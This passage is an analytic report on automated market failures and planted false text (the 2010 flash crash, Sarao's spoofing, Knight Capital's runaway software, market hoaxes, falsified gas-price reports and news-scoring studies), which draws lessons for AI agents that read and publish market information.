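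An AI agent could get into the same loop if it posted more about a topic whenever it counted more posts on that topic, and other agents reposted what it wrote. Each post might be accurate, but the agent would be wrong to treat the count as a measure of public interest.

### How a five-second pause stopped the fall in futures

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers of the seller's contracts, and at one point they had bought about 3,300 more than they had sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, and the E-Mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who buy an asset where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is more expensive, bought E-Minis and sold shares and index funds. Their buying supported E-Mini prices, but their selling pushed share prices down too.

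By 2:45:28 standing offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price had dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At that moment an automatic safeguard at CME paused E-Mini trading for five seconds.

Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange designed the safeguard for cascades of stop-loss orders, in which each forced sale lowers the price enough to set off the next one. For the E-Mini, it paused trading when such a cascade would have moved the price more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.

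The seller's program kept selling after the price began to recover. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and finished at about 2:51, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, while prices were climbing fast. Its average pace was about two and a half times what it had been before the pause. Prices recovered despite this faster selling because other traders were willing to buy again, so the program's selling can't explain the fall by itself.

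It is harder to prove from one event that the pause brought buyers back. The price might have turned anyway, because E-Minis had become very cheap. But the fall ended almost exactly at the pause, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Five seconds gave people very little time to reconsider buying, so many of the new orders probably came from programs, or from people already waiting for a low price.

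### Shares with no buyers

By then, automated pauses were disrupting trading in individual shares. According to the summary in MarketWatch, many market makers had set their systems to pause after a large price move so that staff could check what was happening. The fall in futures and index funds triggered many of these pauses at about the same time.

The firms told the staff that they next had to work out whether the prices were real or a fault in the data, how much they had already lost, and whether their computers could cope with the volume. Because so many kinds of securities were falling at once, some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. There had been no such catastrophe, but the fear of one was still a reason to stop buying. The CNBC anchors of April 2025 similarly inferred from a jump in prices that there had been news.

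Some firms offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to manual trading and could follow only some of their usual shares. Meanwhile, sell orders kept coming, many of them stop-loss orders from private investors. Firms that normally filled such orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges, which had fewer and fewer buyers.

In some shares the only quotes left were stub quotes, which market makers post at absurd prices, such as one cent or $100,000, to meet a duty to quote when they do not want to trade. A program instructed to sell at the best available price could therefore sell at one cent. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of the 2:40 price. By about 3:00 most prices were back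 to normal.

That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every trade that was 60% or more off. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, but one who had sold for $17 did not. The firms complained that the process had not been transparent and told the staff that the prospect of cancellations had affected their willingness to trade. A firm that buys at a very low price and sells during the recovery may later learn that only its purchase was cancelled, which means it has sold shares it does not own. A way to undo mistakes would be useful for agents too, but uncertainty about which actions will be undone can drive away those who would have corrected the error.

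CME's pause stopped everyone at once, so nobody could sell at a bad price while the buyers were away. The firms' own pauses, by contrast, removed buyers while the sellers' programs kept running. Each firm's precaution was sensible, but together they amounted to a common-input failure because the same falling prices triggered them. The staff drew a similar lesson, that one firm can withdraw without much effect but a liquidity crisis can develop if many do so together.

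### How much one seller explains

The staff's account drew objections, mostly to the attention it gave a single order. CME said the order's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the E-Minis traded that day and less than 9% of those traded while the seller was active.

Those percentages are accurate but not very informative, because the total includes every resale among high-frequency traders. Net selling by longer-term investors is a better comparison. The staff calculated that between 2:32 and 2:45 such investors sold more than 80,000 contracts net and others bought about 50,000. The program's 35,000 were over 40% of those sales. Without them, buying would have slightly exceeded selling, if nothing else had changed. (Something else would have, since some of the buyers presumably came in only because the price was falling.)

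The data firm Nanex made a more technical objection, arguing that the seller never sent orders that would execute immediately and instead posted offers and waited for buyers. If so, the program would have been much less likely to push the price down directly. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. Kirilenko and colleagues report both claims in a footnote. Menkveld and Yueshen's seems more reliable because it is based on the seller's own trades.

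In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen offered a further explanation, supported by what they called "suggestive evidence", that the links between markets had broken down. A large seller in one market depends on arbitrageurs to bring in demand from the others, and without them it can sell only to buyers already in that market. An article about the paper in INSEAD Knowledge adds that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. This fits the staff's account, in which the arbitrageurs also became unable or unwilling to buy enough. The day after the report's release, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*), which is a fair summary.

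### High-frequency traders that behaved as usual

Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether the traders who usually act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers had behaved differently during the crash. Their data covered more than 15,000 accounts, from which they selected those that traded regularly but held few contracts at any time. They based the selection only on trading from 3 to 5 May, so that behaviour during the crash could not affect it. They classified the 16 most active accounts as high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200 on an average day, as market makers.

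For each group they estimated how its holdings moved with the price from one second to the next:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + Σ β(i) × Δp(t−i)/0.25 + ε(t), for i = 0 to 20

y(t) is the number of contracts the group holds in second t, Δy is the change in that number, and Δp is the change in price. Dividing by 0.25 converts the price change into ticks, the smallest steps the price can move. Each β measures how many contracts the group tends to buy for each tick that the price rose i seconds earlier, and δ measures how strongly the group returns to holding nothing. α is a constant, φ is the carry-over from the previous second's change, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

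On the three ordinary days, the high-frequency traders bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, within the same second and for a few seconds afterwards. The market makers did the opposite within the same second, which is the traditional way to cushion a price move. During the crash, only the market makers' pattern changed. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined on any of the four days. They could not have absorbed a 75,000-contract sale, and nothing in their usual behaviour suggested that they would try. The paper makes no claim about cause, because prices and holdings influence each other.

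The finding only partly defends these traders. A program that sells into small falls all week without doing harm will also sell into a large one, and on 6 May the high-frequency traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts just as the buyers were disappearing. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, was more critical and concluded that their trading appeared to have made the fall worse. The two conclusions are compatible, because traders can make a fall worse without changing how they trade. This is a problem for anyone who supervises agents, since a monitor that compares each program with its own past behaviour would probably have raised no alarm about the high-frequency traders.

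The paper also does not independently corroborate the official account. The staff based part of their narrative on the paper's first version, and all four economists had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The economists analysed the same data as the staff, and the CFTC reviewed what they released.

### The spoofing case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, the CFTC brought a case that pointed to a different contributor, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis through his own company. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) accused him of designing an automated system, from June 2009 onwards, to manipulate the contract's price. His alleged method was spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. If the order book shows offers to sell 6,000 contracts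 and to buy 1,000, other traders and programs will expect the price to fall, and some will sell before it does. If 5,000 of the offers to sell are fake, the spoofer can buy at the lower price and then cancel the fake offers.

A spoof order works much like a planted headline. It is public, and programs treat it as evidence of what other traders want, but that evidence is false. If spoofing did contribute to the crash, some of the crash's inputs were deceptive after all, although none of them were text.

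The CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in a related criminal case and had admitted the CFTC's allegations in a proposed settlement of the civil case. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* summarises the terms as more than $38 million in penalties and a permanent trading ban. The settlement covered successful manipulation on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, and tens of thousands of attempts over five years.

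None of this establishes that Sarao caused the crash. When the CFTC (2015) announced the case, it alleged only that his conduct had contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash. His admission in a settlement is good evidence of what he did, but he had no special knowledge of how thousands of other traders responded. Spoofing alone also seems insufficient to explain the crash, since he manipulated the price on at least eleven other days without a comparable collapse.

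Aldrich and colleagues analysed the whole order book to the millisecond, including orders that never led to a trade, and concluded that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash. Their data suited this question better than that of Kirilenko and colleagues, whose records contain only completed trades and so leave out spoof orders. The conclusion seems right for the crash as a whole, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution.

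### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In the flash crash, programs at many firms reacted to each other. Two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through its own software, with no attacker and no false input. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs what happened from the firm's code and records.

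The program at fault split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no way to detect when to stop. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

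In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. It was meant to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's on/off flag. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg.

That server received 212 small customer orders and sent out millions of child orders in about 45 minutes. These led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 19,000 for each customer order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders were complete, but the program sending the child orders never received that information. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of other stock it had not meant to sell. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades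 made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the faulty program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to the program sending the orders. The program kept trading while technicians searched for the fault. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

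All 212 orders were genuine, so checking their source would not have helped Knight. The SEC identified two simpler measures that might have helped. A second technician could have checked the installation, and the system could have compared the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it. The comparison is the more useful precedent for AI agents because it doesn't require knowing why the program has gone wrong. An agent that receives 212 requests and takes 4 million actions should be stopped whatever the cause. Knight also lacked a kill switch for this program, meaning a control outside it that stops its orders at once, although one of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some strategies.

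Knight had an earlier, smaller accident involving bad data. In October 2011 it tested its disaster recovery systems over a weekend, and on the Monday morning one trading desk kept using the test data to generate real offers. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added the test data to a checklist, but the SEC criticised it for not checking whether its other systems could send out wrong orders for other reasons.

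The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first action under a rule on brokers' risk controls. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order describes Knight's own failure in unusual detail but does not trace how other firms' programs reacted, so it is better evidence about a failure at one firm than about a series of reactions across firms.

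### The CFTC's discussion after the AP tweet

On 30 April 2013, a week after the false tweet from the Associated Press account, the CFTC's Technology Advisory Committee met mainly to discuss the reporting of financial contracts called swaps. Its chair, commissioner Scott O'Malia, had added a session on the tweet. In *Opening Statement*, O'Malia (2013) wanted an open discussion with the committee's members, including the exchanges on which prices had fallen, before anyone proposed rules. He thought social media had become a new force in markets and that regulators needed to start working out a response.

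Chilton (2013) was more worried. In *Meltdown Moments*, he called it "likely" that high-frequency traders had made money both as prices fell and as they rose, but he offered no data. The Toronto trading records only partly support this claim, because the faster firms there avoided losses, which is not the same as profiting in both directions.

According to the Associated Press' report on the meeting, *US regulators looking at dealing with social media* (2013), the commissioners outlined no immediate action. Chilton suggested tougher cybersecurity rules for investment firms and others that trade. Such rules might have been worthwhile, but they would not have prevented this event, because the hackers attacked the Associated Press, not a trading firm.

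According to the same report, the CFTC, the SEC and the FBI were investigating. Neither commissioner's statement contains a finding on whether programs had read the tweet and sold, and it is unclear whether either agency ever published one. Trading records alone could not have answered that question, for the same reason the Toronto data could not. After the 2010 crash, the staff filled such gaps by interviewing trading firms. For the tweet, they would have had to ask each firm which text its programs received and what they did with it.

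## Enforcement cases against people who planted false text

To win a case over a market hoax, a government lawyer has to prove who planted the false text, but not which readers believed it. Court and agency records therefore include details that trading data leave out, such as whose reputation the manipulator used to make the text credible and how much money the manipulator made. They contain almost no information about whether people or programs traded on the text.

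Four American cases have detailed records. In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a former employee of the press-release service Internet Wire, got the service to publish a false release about Emulex, a maker of computer communications devices. In January 2013 James Alan Craig, a share trader in Scotland, posted false tweets about the technology company Audience and the drug company Sarepta. In May 2015 someone filed a takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon in the name of a firm that did not exist. In January 2024 hackers used the SEC's account on X to announce falsely that the agency had approved funds that hold Bitcoin.

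In the table below, the Emulex column draws on the SEC (2000), the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) and the trial judge's opinion in a later lawsuit, *Hart v. Internet Wire, Inc.* (Pollack, 2001). The Craig column uses the SEC's complaint (2015) and its *Court Enters Final Judgment Against James Alan Craig* (2019). The Avon column uses the SEC's announcement of an asset freeze (2015), its report of the final judgments (2020) and Primack's *SEC enables Avon stock scam, and doesn't seem to care* (2015). For the Bitcoin case, the prices come from Fortune (2024), the timings from the SEC (2024) and the sentence from the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*.

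| | Emulex, 2000 | Audience and Sarepta, 2013 | Avon, 2015 | Bitcoin, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | Chief executive gone, accounts under investigation | Fraud investigation; tainted drug trial | Takeover at nearly three times the share price | SEC approval of Bitcoin funds |
| Channel | Internet Wire, then Bloomberg | Twitter | EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings | X |
| Borrowed credential | The company's name | Names and logos of two research firms | An official database | The SEC's real account |
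| Price move | −59% in 16 minutes | −28% and −16% | +20% | +3%, then −6% |
| Manipulator's gain | Over $241,000 | $97 in total | About $5,000 | Unknown; one accomplice received about $50,000 |
| Time to correction | 59 minutes to a trading halt, 87 to Bloomberg's report of the hoax | 2 hours 46 minutes for Audience; no direct denial for Sarepta | About 90 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Outcome | 44 months in prison, about $353,000 in gains, avoided losses and interest, and a $102,642 penalty | $217 in gains and interest, and an injunction | $470,000 penalty for the trader, $1 million for two companies | 14 months in prison and $50,000 forfeited, for the accomplice |

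Jakob pleaded guilty, as did Eric Council, the accomplice in the Bitcoin case. Craig and the two companies in the Avon case settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the Avon trader, Nedko Nedev, lost by default. The accounts of the Craig and Avon schemes therefore come from the SEC and were not tested at trial.

### Real channels, false authors

Craig's accounts used the research firms' logos and slightly altered versions of their names, so a careful reader could have spotted the fakes. The Avon and Bitcoin texts appeared where genuine ones would, so a program that checked only the source would have accepted both, along with the tweet from the hacked AP account.

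The mistake in the Avon case was to trust the offer because it appeared on EDGAR. The database published about 4,000 filings a day automatically, and an SEC spokesman told Primack that it was a repository "for what is filed, not what is accurate." EDGAR correctly recorded PTG Capital as the filer, but PTG Capital did not exist. The filing was still the first item listed for Avon the next day, because SEC rules allowed only the filer to request its removal. An agent that searched the database a week later could have treated the offer as current, much as Google's crawler treated the old United article.

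The text itself gave better grounds for doubt. It twice called the buyer TPG Capital, the name of a real investment firm, and reporters could find no trace of PTG Capital or its lawyers. Most traders seem to have been sceptical. The offer was $18.75 a share, and Avon had been trading at about $6.50. A 20% rise took the price to about $7.80, which is what a share would be worth to someone who gave the offer an 11% chance of being real:

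(7.80 − 6.50) ÷ (18.75 − 6.50) ≈ 0.11

This estimate is crude because genuine offers can also fall through and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading during the rise. But it suggests that a planted text can move a price substantially even when most readers doubt it.

The false Bitcoin post was easier to check. The SEC publishes its decisions on its website and uses social media only to repeat them, so a program that knew this could have checked the website and found no such decision. The SEC had also made the account easier to hack. In July 2023 its staff asked X to turn off an extra login check, and they did not turn it back on until after the attack.

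Traders widely expected the approval, which probably explains why the post raised the price by only about 3%. The denial then lowered the price to about $45,200, roughly $1,500 below where it had started. Some traders may have taken the denial to mean that approval was in doubt, although the SEC had said only that it had not yet approved the funds. It approved them the next day.

### Delays between the text and the price

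Prices took far longer to react to the Emulex and Audience hoaxes than to the AP tweet, which is evidence that programs did not read those two hoaxes and sell immediately.

Internet Wire issued the Emulex release at 9:30 a.m. Eastern time, and other news services, including Bloomberg, automatically rebroadcast it. But the share price collapsed after Bloomberg published its own headlines at 10:13 and 10:14. Bloomberg had called Emulex to check the story, but nobody answered. Emulex had its offices in California, where it was 7:13 a.m. when the first headline ran. Bloomberg's editor in chief later defended reporting the release, partly on the grounds that the shares were already dropping. CNBC's anchors made the same weak inference, from a price move to the truth of a report, in April 2025.

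Reuters did not carry the hoax. It had decided earlier that year not to use Internet Wire's news, according to WatersTechnology's *While Reuters Took Precautions, Others Could Face Lawsuits*. Excluding a whole source also loses its true releases, but it blocks forgeries without anyone having to recognise them.

Craig's first tweet about Audience appeared at 11:44 a.m., and he had posted eight by 1:09 p.m. The price did not begin to fall sharply until about 2:19. Three minutes later the fall triggered Nasdaq's circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far too fast. The real research firm called the tweets a hoax at 2:30, and the shares had recovered by 2:38. The complaint doesn't explain the delay of more than two and a half hours between the first tweet and the sharp fall. A program that scanned Twitter for news of fraud investigations would have sold before noon, so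 it is more likely that the price fell after someone with a larger following passed the claim on.

The next day, Sarepta's shares fell within about three minutes and had largely recovered five minutes after that, hours before the company made a statement. In July Craig used the first of his two fake accounts again, this time against the surgical robot maker Intuitive Surgical, but the market did not react. Traders may have remembered the earlier hoax, or too few of them may have seen the claim.

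Craig made about $9 on Audience and $88 on Sarepta because he traded too late each time. The SEC estimated that investors who sold during the two price drops lost about $1.5 million. The harm from a false text evidently doesn't depend on whether its author profits, so an agent that published the same claims by mistake and never traded could have caused the same losses.

### Invented gas trades

Anyone who read the Emulex release could have decided not to believe it. In the American natural gas market around 2000, by contrast, false reports went into a calculation whose result was used in other people's contracts.

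Trade publications asked energy companies for the prices and volumes of their recent gas deals and published an index price for each location. Many buyers and sellers had agreed in advance to trade at the index price. If a utility had contracted for a million units of gas at next month's index price, and false reports raised the index by ten cents per unit, the utility paid an extra $100,000 without ever seeing the reports. In California, the wholesale price of electricity depended partly on gas prices, so an error in the index could affect power bills.

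The CFTC brought its first case of this kind against the energy company Dynegy. According to CFTC's *Dynegy Marketing & Trade and West Coast Power LLC Pay $5 Million* (2002), Dynegy knowingly sent false reports from at least January 2000 to June 2002 to skew the indices in its favour, and had an affiliate pose as the other party to fictitious trades. According to CFTC's *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Imposes a Total of $50 Million* (2004), six more firms agreed in January 2004 to pay $50 million in total. By October 2007 the agency had charged 38 energy companies and 25 individuals and won $308 million in penalties, according to CFTC's *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Continues its Aggressive Enforcement Program* (2007), though those totals include other kinds of manipulation.

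The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale gas and power sales. Its staff report, *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), found that traders usually did the reporting themselves, with little or no supervision. Some filed false reports to benefit their own positions. Others said they were cancelling out false reports from competitors, an explanation the staff called "preposterous", since nobody could have known how large the other falsehoods were.

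Some false reports were close to the truth. Reliant, a Texas energy company, made up whole sets of trades for one monthly index that averaged out at the middle of what its traders thought was the true range. About 65% of the invented sets had midpoints within 1% of the midpoint of its real trades. Traders at Coral Energy reported deals they had seen on an electronic trading platform as well as their own. If a hundred traders report the same deal, the index may count it a hundred times, and one observation then looks like broad agreement. A language-model agent that summarises other agents' posts could easily cause the same repeated counting, even if nobody intended to deceive.

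The false reporting of gas trades went on for years, whereas the false headlines did their damage in minutes. A company soon denies a false headline about itself, but the people harmed by an invented gas trade don't know that it never happened. The publications could ask a firm to name the other party to a trade and then check with that party, and on one occasion the named companies denied any part in the trades. But many firms would not name the other party. The staff concluded that naming the other party was necessary but not sufficient, because two companies can agree on the same false story.

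The staff also recommended that reports come from a company's risk management office, which has no stake in the index, and that companies keep the underlying records for three years. For agents, the equivalent would be to separate the agent that reports a number from the agent that profits from it, and to keep enough records of the number's sources for an outsider to reconstruct it later.

The effect of the false reports on prices is uncertain. In its orders, the CFTC found attempted manipulation and said only that successful attempts could have affected futures prices. FERC's staff blamed California's energy crisis mainly on short supply and bad market design, and could not calculate how much of the high gas price was due to genuine scarcity.

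### Where the law looks for intent

Rule 10b-5 is the SEC's main rule against securities fraud, and the agency used it against Jakob, Craig and Nedev. It bans false or misleading statements about important facts, and other deceptive conduct, in connection with buying or selling securities. The person must have acted with scienter, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Courts also accept recklessness, but only if it is extreme enough to come close to intent. Investors who sue must also show that they relied on the false statement and that it caused their loss.

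The rule doesn't require the person to have made money. Craig implied that it did when he discussed the hoaxes from another of his Twitter accounts, but making only $97 did not protect him from enforcement.

CFTC Rule 180.1, in force since 2011, applies much of the same wording to commodities, futures and swaps, and covers intentional and reckless conduct. One part prohibits sending false reports about market conditions if the sender knew a report was false or recklessly disregarded that fact. It exempts anyone who sends mistaken information to a price reporting service in good faith.

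The CFTC brought the gas cases before that rule existed, under an older ban on knowingly sending false reports that tend to affect a commodity's price. The ban does not require proof that the price moved. Attempted manipulation is a separate charge that requires intent to affect the price and some act towards doing so. Three of the five settlements in January 2004 involved only false reporting, which was easier to prove.

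### False text that nobody meant to write

Suppose a research firm's agent misreads a regulator's notice and publishes a report that the regulator has refused Halden's medicine. A hundred trading agents read the report and sell. Under Rule 10b-5, a court would look for a person who intended to deceive, because the law does not recognise software as having a state of mind. The court would probably not find such a person.

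The closest precedent is the lawsuit that Emulex investors brought against Internet Wire and Bloomberg for passing on Jakob's release. The investors argued that typing errors and inconsistent names should have alerted both companies. Judge Pollack dismissed the case, calling the companies "unwitting dupes". The Second Circuit agreed in *Hart v. Internet Wire, Inc.* (2002) that missing such signs suggested "carelessness or haste" and did not amount to recklessness. It also held that if Bloomberg had implied it had verified the news, that was mainly a question of journalistic ethics.

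On that reasoning, the research firm and the owners of the trading agents would probably not be liable for fraud. But the precedent is not strong, because the appeals court ruled by summary order, which does not bind later courts, and the defendants were relaying someone else's lie. Halden's false report would be the firm's own work, and a judge might be less forgiving of a company that let software publish text no employee had read.

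The answer would also change if the firm's logs showed that the agent had invented regulatory decisions before and the firm kept publishing anyway. Investors could then argue that the danger was known or obvious, which is the test for recklessness. If the firm had bet against Halden's shares, investors could also show a motive, which the Emulex investors could not. Courts want stronger evidence of recklessness when there is no evidence of motive.

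A test based on intent therefore gives operators little incentive to check their agents. An operator that finds errors has to act on them or risk a claim of recklessness, but it can say it didn't know if it never checks. Under Pollack's opinion, people who deliberately avoid learning the facts can't use that defence, but deliberate avoidance is hard to prove.

Some laws require less proof of a defendant's state of mind. Parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which the SEC also invoked against Jakob and Nedev, require only negligence. But the section covers the offer or sale of securities, so it would apply more easily to an operator that was selling shares than to one that only published. Under the laws on gas and power rates, FERC can find that a rate was unjust, or that a company broke its approved terms, without proving intent.

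Knight Capital's case is a more useful model for agents. The SEC did not need to prove intent, because the rule it used required brokers to have adequate controls. A similar duty for anyone whose agent publishes market-moving text would apply before an accident, and compliance would depend on what the operator had built and tested. It would also burden small publishers, and someone would have to decide which text counts as market-moving.

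### Hoaxes that left no case

Like the three famous headlines, these cases are a selected sample, because they include only hoaxes that the authorities traced to someone. Craig and Nedev gained little, which might mean that such schemes pay badly or that the people who made more were never identified.

Failed attempts are also missing from the files, except for Craig's tweet about Intuitive Surgical and a false takeover offer for Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory, allegedly made by Nedev's group in December 2012. According to Courthouse News, Rocky Mountain's shares rose only 4.6%, the company publicly questioned the offer's credibility, and Nedev did not sell. Both attempts are included because the SEC was pursuing the same people over hoaxes that had moved prices more.

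For agents, the most important bias in these cases is probably that they favor false text that someone could quickly expose. Emulex knew that its chief executive had not resigned, and Avon knew that it had received no offer. The false gas reports had no such obvious victim, and they came to light mostly after California's energy crisis led regulators to examine the whole market. Much of what agents publish for each other, such as estimates, summaries and counts, resembles the gas reports more than a takeover offer.

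## Market studies of programs that read the news

The hoaxes and crashes described so far are on record because something went wrong. Economists have also studied thousands of news articles, most of which caused no trouble, so they can estimate how much machine reading moves prices on an ordinary day. This is difficult because when a share rises on good news, the buyers may be programs trading on a score for the article or people who have read it, and both push the price up.

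### A vendor's scoring errors

*First to "Read" the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) uses mistakes by the software vendor RavenPack to separate the effect of its news scores from the effect of the news itself. RavenPack scores each article on the Dow Jones newswire and delivers the scores to subscribers about 300 milliseconds after publication. Its relevance score runs from 0 to 100, and the company advises clients to ignore anything below 90. A bank that advises on a takeover typically scores about 20.

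RavenPack launched this service in April 2009 and released improved versions in 2011 and 2012. It also ran each version on articles going back to February 2004. The economists could therefore compare the score subscribers had received for an article with the newest version's score, which they treated as correct.

| Score at the time | Newest score | Expected price reaction |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Fast and lasting |
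| High | Low | Fast, then reversed |
| Low | High | Slow, then lasting |
| Low | Low | Almost none |

To measure the effect of a wrongly high score, they needed similar articles that had reached the market without one. They used articles from before April 2009 that the old software would have misjudged in the same way, at a time when RavenPack did not yet deliver its scores fast enough for this kind of trading. They estimated

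R = a + b(L × T) + cL + dT + controls + e

where R is the share's return from one second before the article to five seconds after it. T is the article's tone (+1, 0 or −1), and L is 1 after the launch and 0 before it. The coefficient b measures how much further the price moved in the direction of the tone once subscribers had the score. It came to between 0.47 and 0.56 basis points, depending on the controls. A basis point is a hundredth of one per cent, so on a $40 Halden share the error would be worth about a fifth of a cent.

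Prices began to reverse about 30 seconds after the article, and most of the move had disappeared within two minutes. The regression estimate of the reversal is 0.60 to 0.67 basis points, but chance alone would produce an estimate that large about one time in five. The evidence that bad scores moved prices is therefore stronger than the evidence that the moves reversed, though a chart of average returns shows both. The published version (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2020) describes "small price distortions that are corrected quickly."

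The scores also did some good. For relevant articles, the economists measured the speed of the reaction as

|R(−1, 5)| ÷ (|R(−1, 5)| + |R(6, 120)|)

which is the share of the movement over two minutes that came in the first five seconds. It averaged 13.2%. Articles that RavenPack had correctly marked as relevant scored 1.3 percentage points higher than relevant ones it had missed, and before the launch there was no significant difference between the two groups. The comparison covers about 322,000 pairings of an article with a company between April 2009 and September 2012, of which RavenPack had missed 7,342. Trading also became more expensive in the five seconds after a correctly marked article, presumably because market makers feared that subscribers knew more than they did.

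Von Beschwitz and colleagues attribute the correction after 30 seconds to people, who are slower than programs but understand what they read. That is plausible, but they infer it from timing, since their data do not identify the traders. If that's right, the market was resilient because it had both kinds of reader and the people did not depend on the score the programs used. The market would have less of that protection if the slower readers were language models fed by the same vendor.

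The mistakes were also mild. RavenPack had misjudged how much an article concerned a company, and anyone who opened the article could see that. Opening the Emulex press release in 2000 would not have helped in the same way, because the release itself was false. The study is good evidence about misreading, but it provides little evidence about how fast a market recovers from false text that programs have read correctly.

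### Old news in new combinations

Much of the news that traders see repeats something published earlier. The bankruptcy story that drove down United Airlines shares in 2008 was an extreme case. In *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, Tetlock (2011) measured a story's staleness by how closely its text resembled the previous ten stories about the same company. Share prices reacted less to stale stories, as they should. But the return on a day of stale news tended to reverse over the following week, which suggests that part of the reaction was a mistake. Individual investors traded more aggressively when the news was stale, and the reversals were larger in shares they traded heavily.

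In *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, Fedyk and Hodson (2019) studied which old stories people mistake for new ones. They used over 17 million articles that appeared on Bloomberg terminals from 2000 to 2014, all tagged as highly relevant to a particular company. In 48% of the articles, at least 80% of the distinct words had already appeared in similar recent stories about the same company.

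The study counted an article as old if the five closest earlier stories contained at least 60% of its words. It classed an old article as a reprint if a single earlier story contained at least 80% of those shared words, and otherwise as a recombination, which draws on several sources but adds nothing new. On 3 October 2012, for example, one service reported that the biotechnology company Celgene would collaborate with a smaller firm, VentiRx, and Bloomberg reported that Celgene had an option to buy it. A third service then combined both facts in one article.

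The economists first tested 41 finance professionals on headlines about two invented companies. The reprints and recombinations had the same average length, and on average 81.1% of their words had appeared in earlier headlines. On a scale from 1 to 7, the professionals rated the novelty of recombinations at 3.03 and of reprints at 2.61, compared with 4.52 for headlines with real news. Recombinations were rated more novel than reprints by 72% of the professionals and less novel by 19%.

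Prices showed the same pattern. When 10% of a company's stories on a given day were recombinations instead of reprints, its share price moved 13 basis points more, in either direction, on the next trading day. That would be about five cents on a Halden share. The larger moves were also more likely to reverse within a week. Between 2001 and 2014, the overall reaction to old news weakened, while the extra reaction to recombinations grew. In the published version, Fedyk and Hodson (2023) report that the effect holds for both good and bad news and at different levels of investor attention.

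Counting shared words is a rough way to detect old facts, because "Regulator refuses Halden's medicine" and "Regulator approves Halden's medicine" share most of their words but report opposite decisions. The economists got similar results when they repeated the analysis with only the stories that were at least 90% stale. That eases the concern, although a single new word can still change what a story reports. Their market data also can't show whether people or programs were fooled. Filters for exact duplicates at trading firms could explain the trend over time, but so could better-informed human readers.

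The finding is a problem for AI agents no matter who was trading in 2014, because an agent that reads four posts and publishes a summary has written a recombination. If half of the summary comes from one post and half from another, software that compares it only with the closest earlier text will score it as half new. Comparing it with all the earlier texts together would show that none of it is new, provided the software has them all. Even then, a reader could mistake the summary for independent confirmation, as with the Reuters alert of 7 April 2025.

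### Paid articles and the distrust they spread

The most thorough study of planted articles is *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019). It began with a whistleblower, Rick Pearson, who went undercover among people who paid writers to praise small companies on investment websites. The SEC then investigated, and the researchers obtained 171 of the paid articles, written by 20 authors about 47 companies.

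They compared these with genuine articles published on the same site at the same time. Over the next three days, unusual trading volume was more than 50% higher after the false articles, and share volatility not explained by the wider market was about 40% higher. Among companies in the smallest tenth by the New York Stock Exchange's standards, share prices rose by an average of 8% over six months, then fell within a year to 2.5% below where they started. The comparison showed no effect on large companies' share prices.

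The price pattern probably reflects a whole promotional campaign, not just the false articles. Small companies were more likely to issue press releases and regulatory filings when the articles appeared, and company insiders seem to have positioned themselves to profit.

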